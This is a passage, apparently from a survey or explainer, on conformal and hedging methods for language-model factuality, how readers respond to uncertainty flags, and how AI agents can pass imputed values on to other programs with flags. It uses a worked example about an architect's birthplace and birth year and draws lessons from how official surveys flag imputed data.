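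Deletion can also remove a claim that a later one depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* deals with this by mapping the logical dependencies between claims, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead steers the model towards complete answers whose claims score well. This produced more useful answers than deleting claims afterwards, especially when the claims depended strongly on one another.

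Conformal methods can also produce complete alternative answers. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a method that aims to return a set containing at least one correct answer at a chosen rate, though the reader still has to work out which answers are correct.

A less specific claim keeps some of the information that deletion removes. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims in more general terms, and on two sets of factual questions its answers became more accurate as they became less specific. Six of the ten Marsh drafts support "born in Leeds", while all ten support "born in Yorkshire". Six support "1961", nine support "the 1960s" and all ten support "between 1958 and 1964". The vaguer statement is useful to someone who needs only the region or the decade. But it is still filled in,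 and its wording doesn't show that the web page doesn't mention Yorkshire.

### What readers do with hedges and flags

There is less evidence about how readers respond. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues which suggests that verbal hedges can make people less likely to rely on a model when they should not. *MetaFaith* cites earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made people working with AI more cautious and more accurate.

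Several of the newer studies measured which answers people preferred. 83% of the time, raters chose answers produced with the *MetaFaith* instructions over answers produced with a simple request to hedge. Hedges from Liu and colleagues' 2026 method won 95% to 98% of comparisons with an earlier training method on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. These preferences do not show that a reader would check Marsh's birthplace before printing it.

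People also disagree about what makes a good summary. Kirchhof and colleagues showed raters ten sampled answers and asked which of two summaries described the answers better. The raters agreed almost perfectly when one summary was deliberately wrong (0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but agreement fell to 0.44 when the choice was between a full summary and a single answer.

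Experience with official data suggests that readers need a practical way to use information about what was filled in. In NISS's *Accounting for Missing Data in Educational Surveys*, an expert panel reported that analysts had often treated imputed values as reported ones because they had no better alternative. In a model's answer, a flag might link to the source the reader should check, or let the reader hide every filled-in claim.

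### Passing filled-in values to another program

A program may read only the value in an answer and ignore any hedge around it. NCES notes that standard statistical software likewise treats imputed values as observed. If an AI agent fills in "1961" in a spreadsheet, the next step can mistake it for a known value in the same way.

Suppose another program has to decide whether Jane Marsh qualifies for a prize open to architects who were born in Leeds and turn 65 by the end of 2026. Its conclusion depends on what it receives:

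| What the first program passes on | What the second program can conclude |
|---|---|
| Leeds, 1961 | She qualifies |
| Leeds, 1961, both flagged as filled in | She qualifies only if two filled-in values are right |
| Separate probabilities for place and year | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance, if they are independent |
| Yorkshire, 1960s | It can't tell |
| No birthplace or year | It can't tell, and has to ask for them |
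| All ten drafts | She qualifies in six of the ten |

She is old enough in seven drafts, because a birth year of either 1961 or 1958 meets the age limit. Multiplying by the probability for Leeds gives the wrong result because the drafts that say Leeds also say 1961.

If the first program passes on complete drafts, the second can follow Rubin's method by making its decision once for each draft and then pooling the results. It must not mix values from different drafts. If it has to fill another gap, it draws a new value in each run, so the total stays at ten runs however many steps follow. Where ten runs are too many, the first program could pass on one draft with flags, and the second could request the others only when a flagged value affects the decision.

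The draws also need flags. If the prize required a degree from Sheffield, all ten drafts would meet that condition, and only a flag would show that the web page doesn't support the degree. Any result calculated from a flagged value needs a flag too. The last program can then report what share of a total comes from filled-in values, a measure that Statistics Canada recommends. If a £50,000 budget includes an invented price of £10,000, the share is 20%.

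Without a flag, an invented value can later appear to have a source. Suppose the agent saves "1961" in the firm's staff database and another agent searches it a year later. A check against documents will find the date there and mark it as supported.

Such a record is hard to repair. *Recovering The Item-Level Edit And Imputation Flags In The 1977-1997 Censuses* describes five US censuses of manufacturing for which researchers had the data on individual plants but not the flags, so they struggled to tell which values the Census Bureau had changed or imputed. The flags could be rebuilt only because someone recovered the bureau's old processing files. An agent that saves one value and discards its drafts may leave nothing from which to rebuild the flags.
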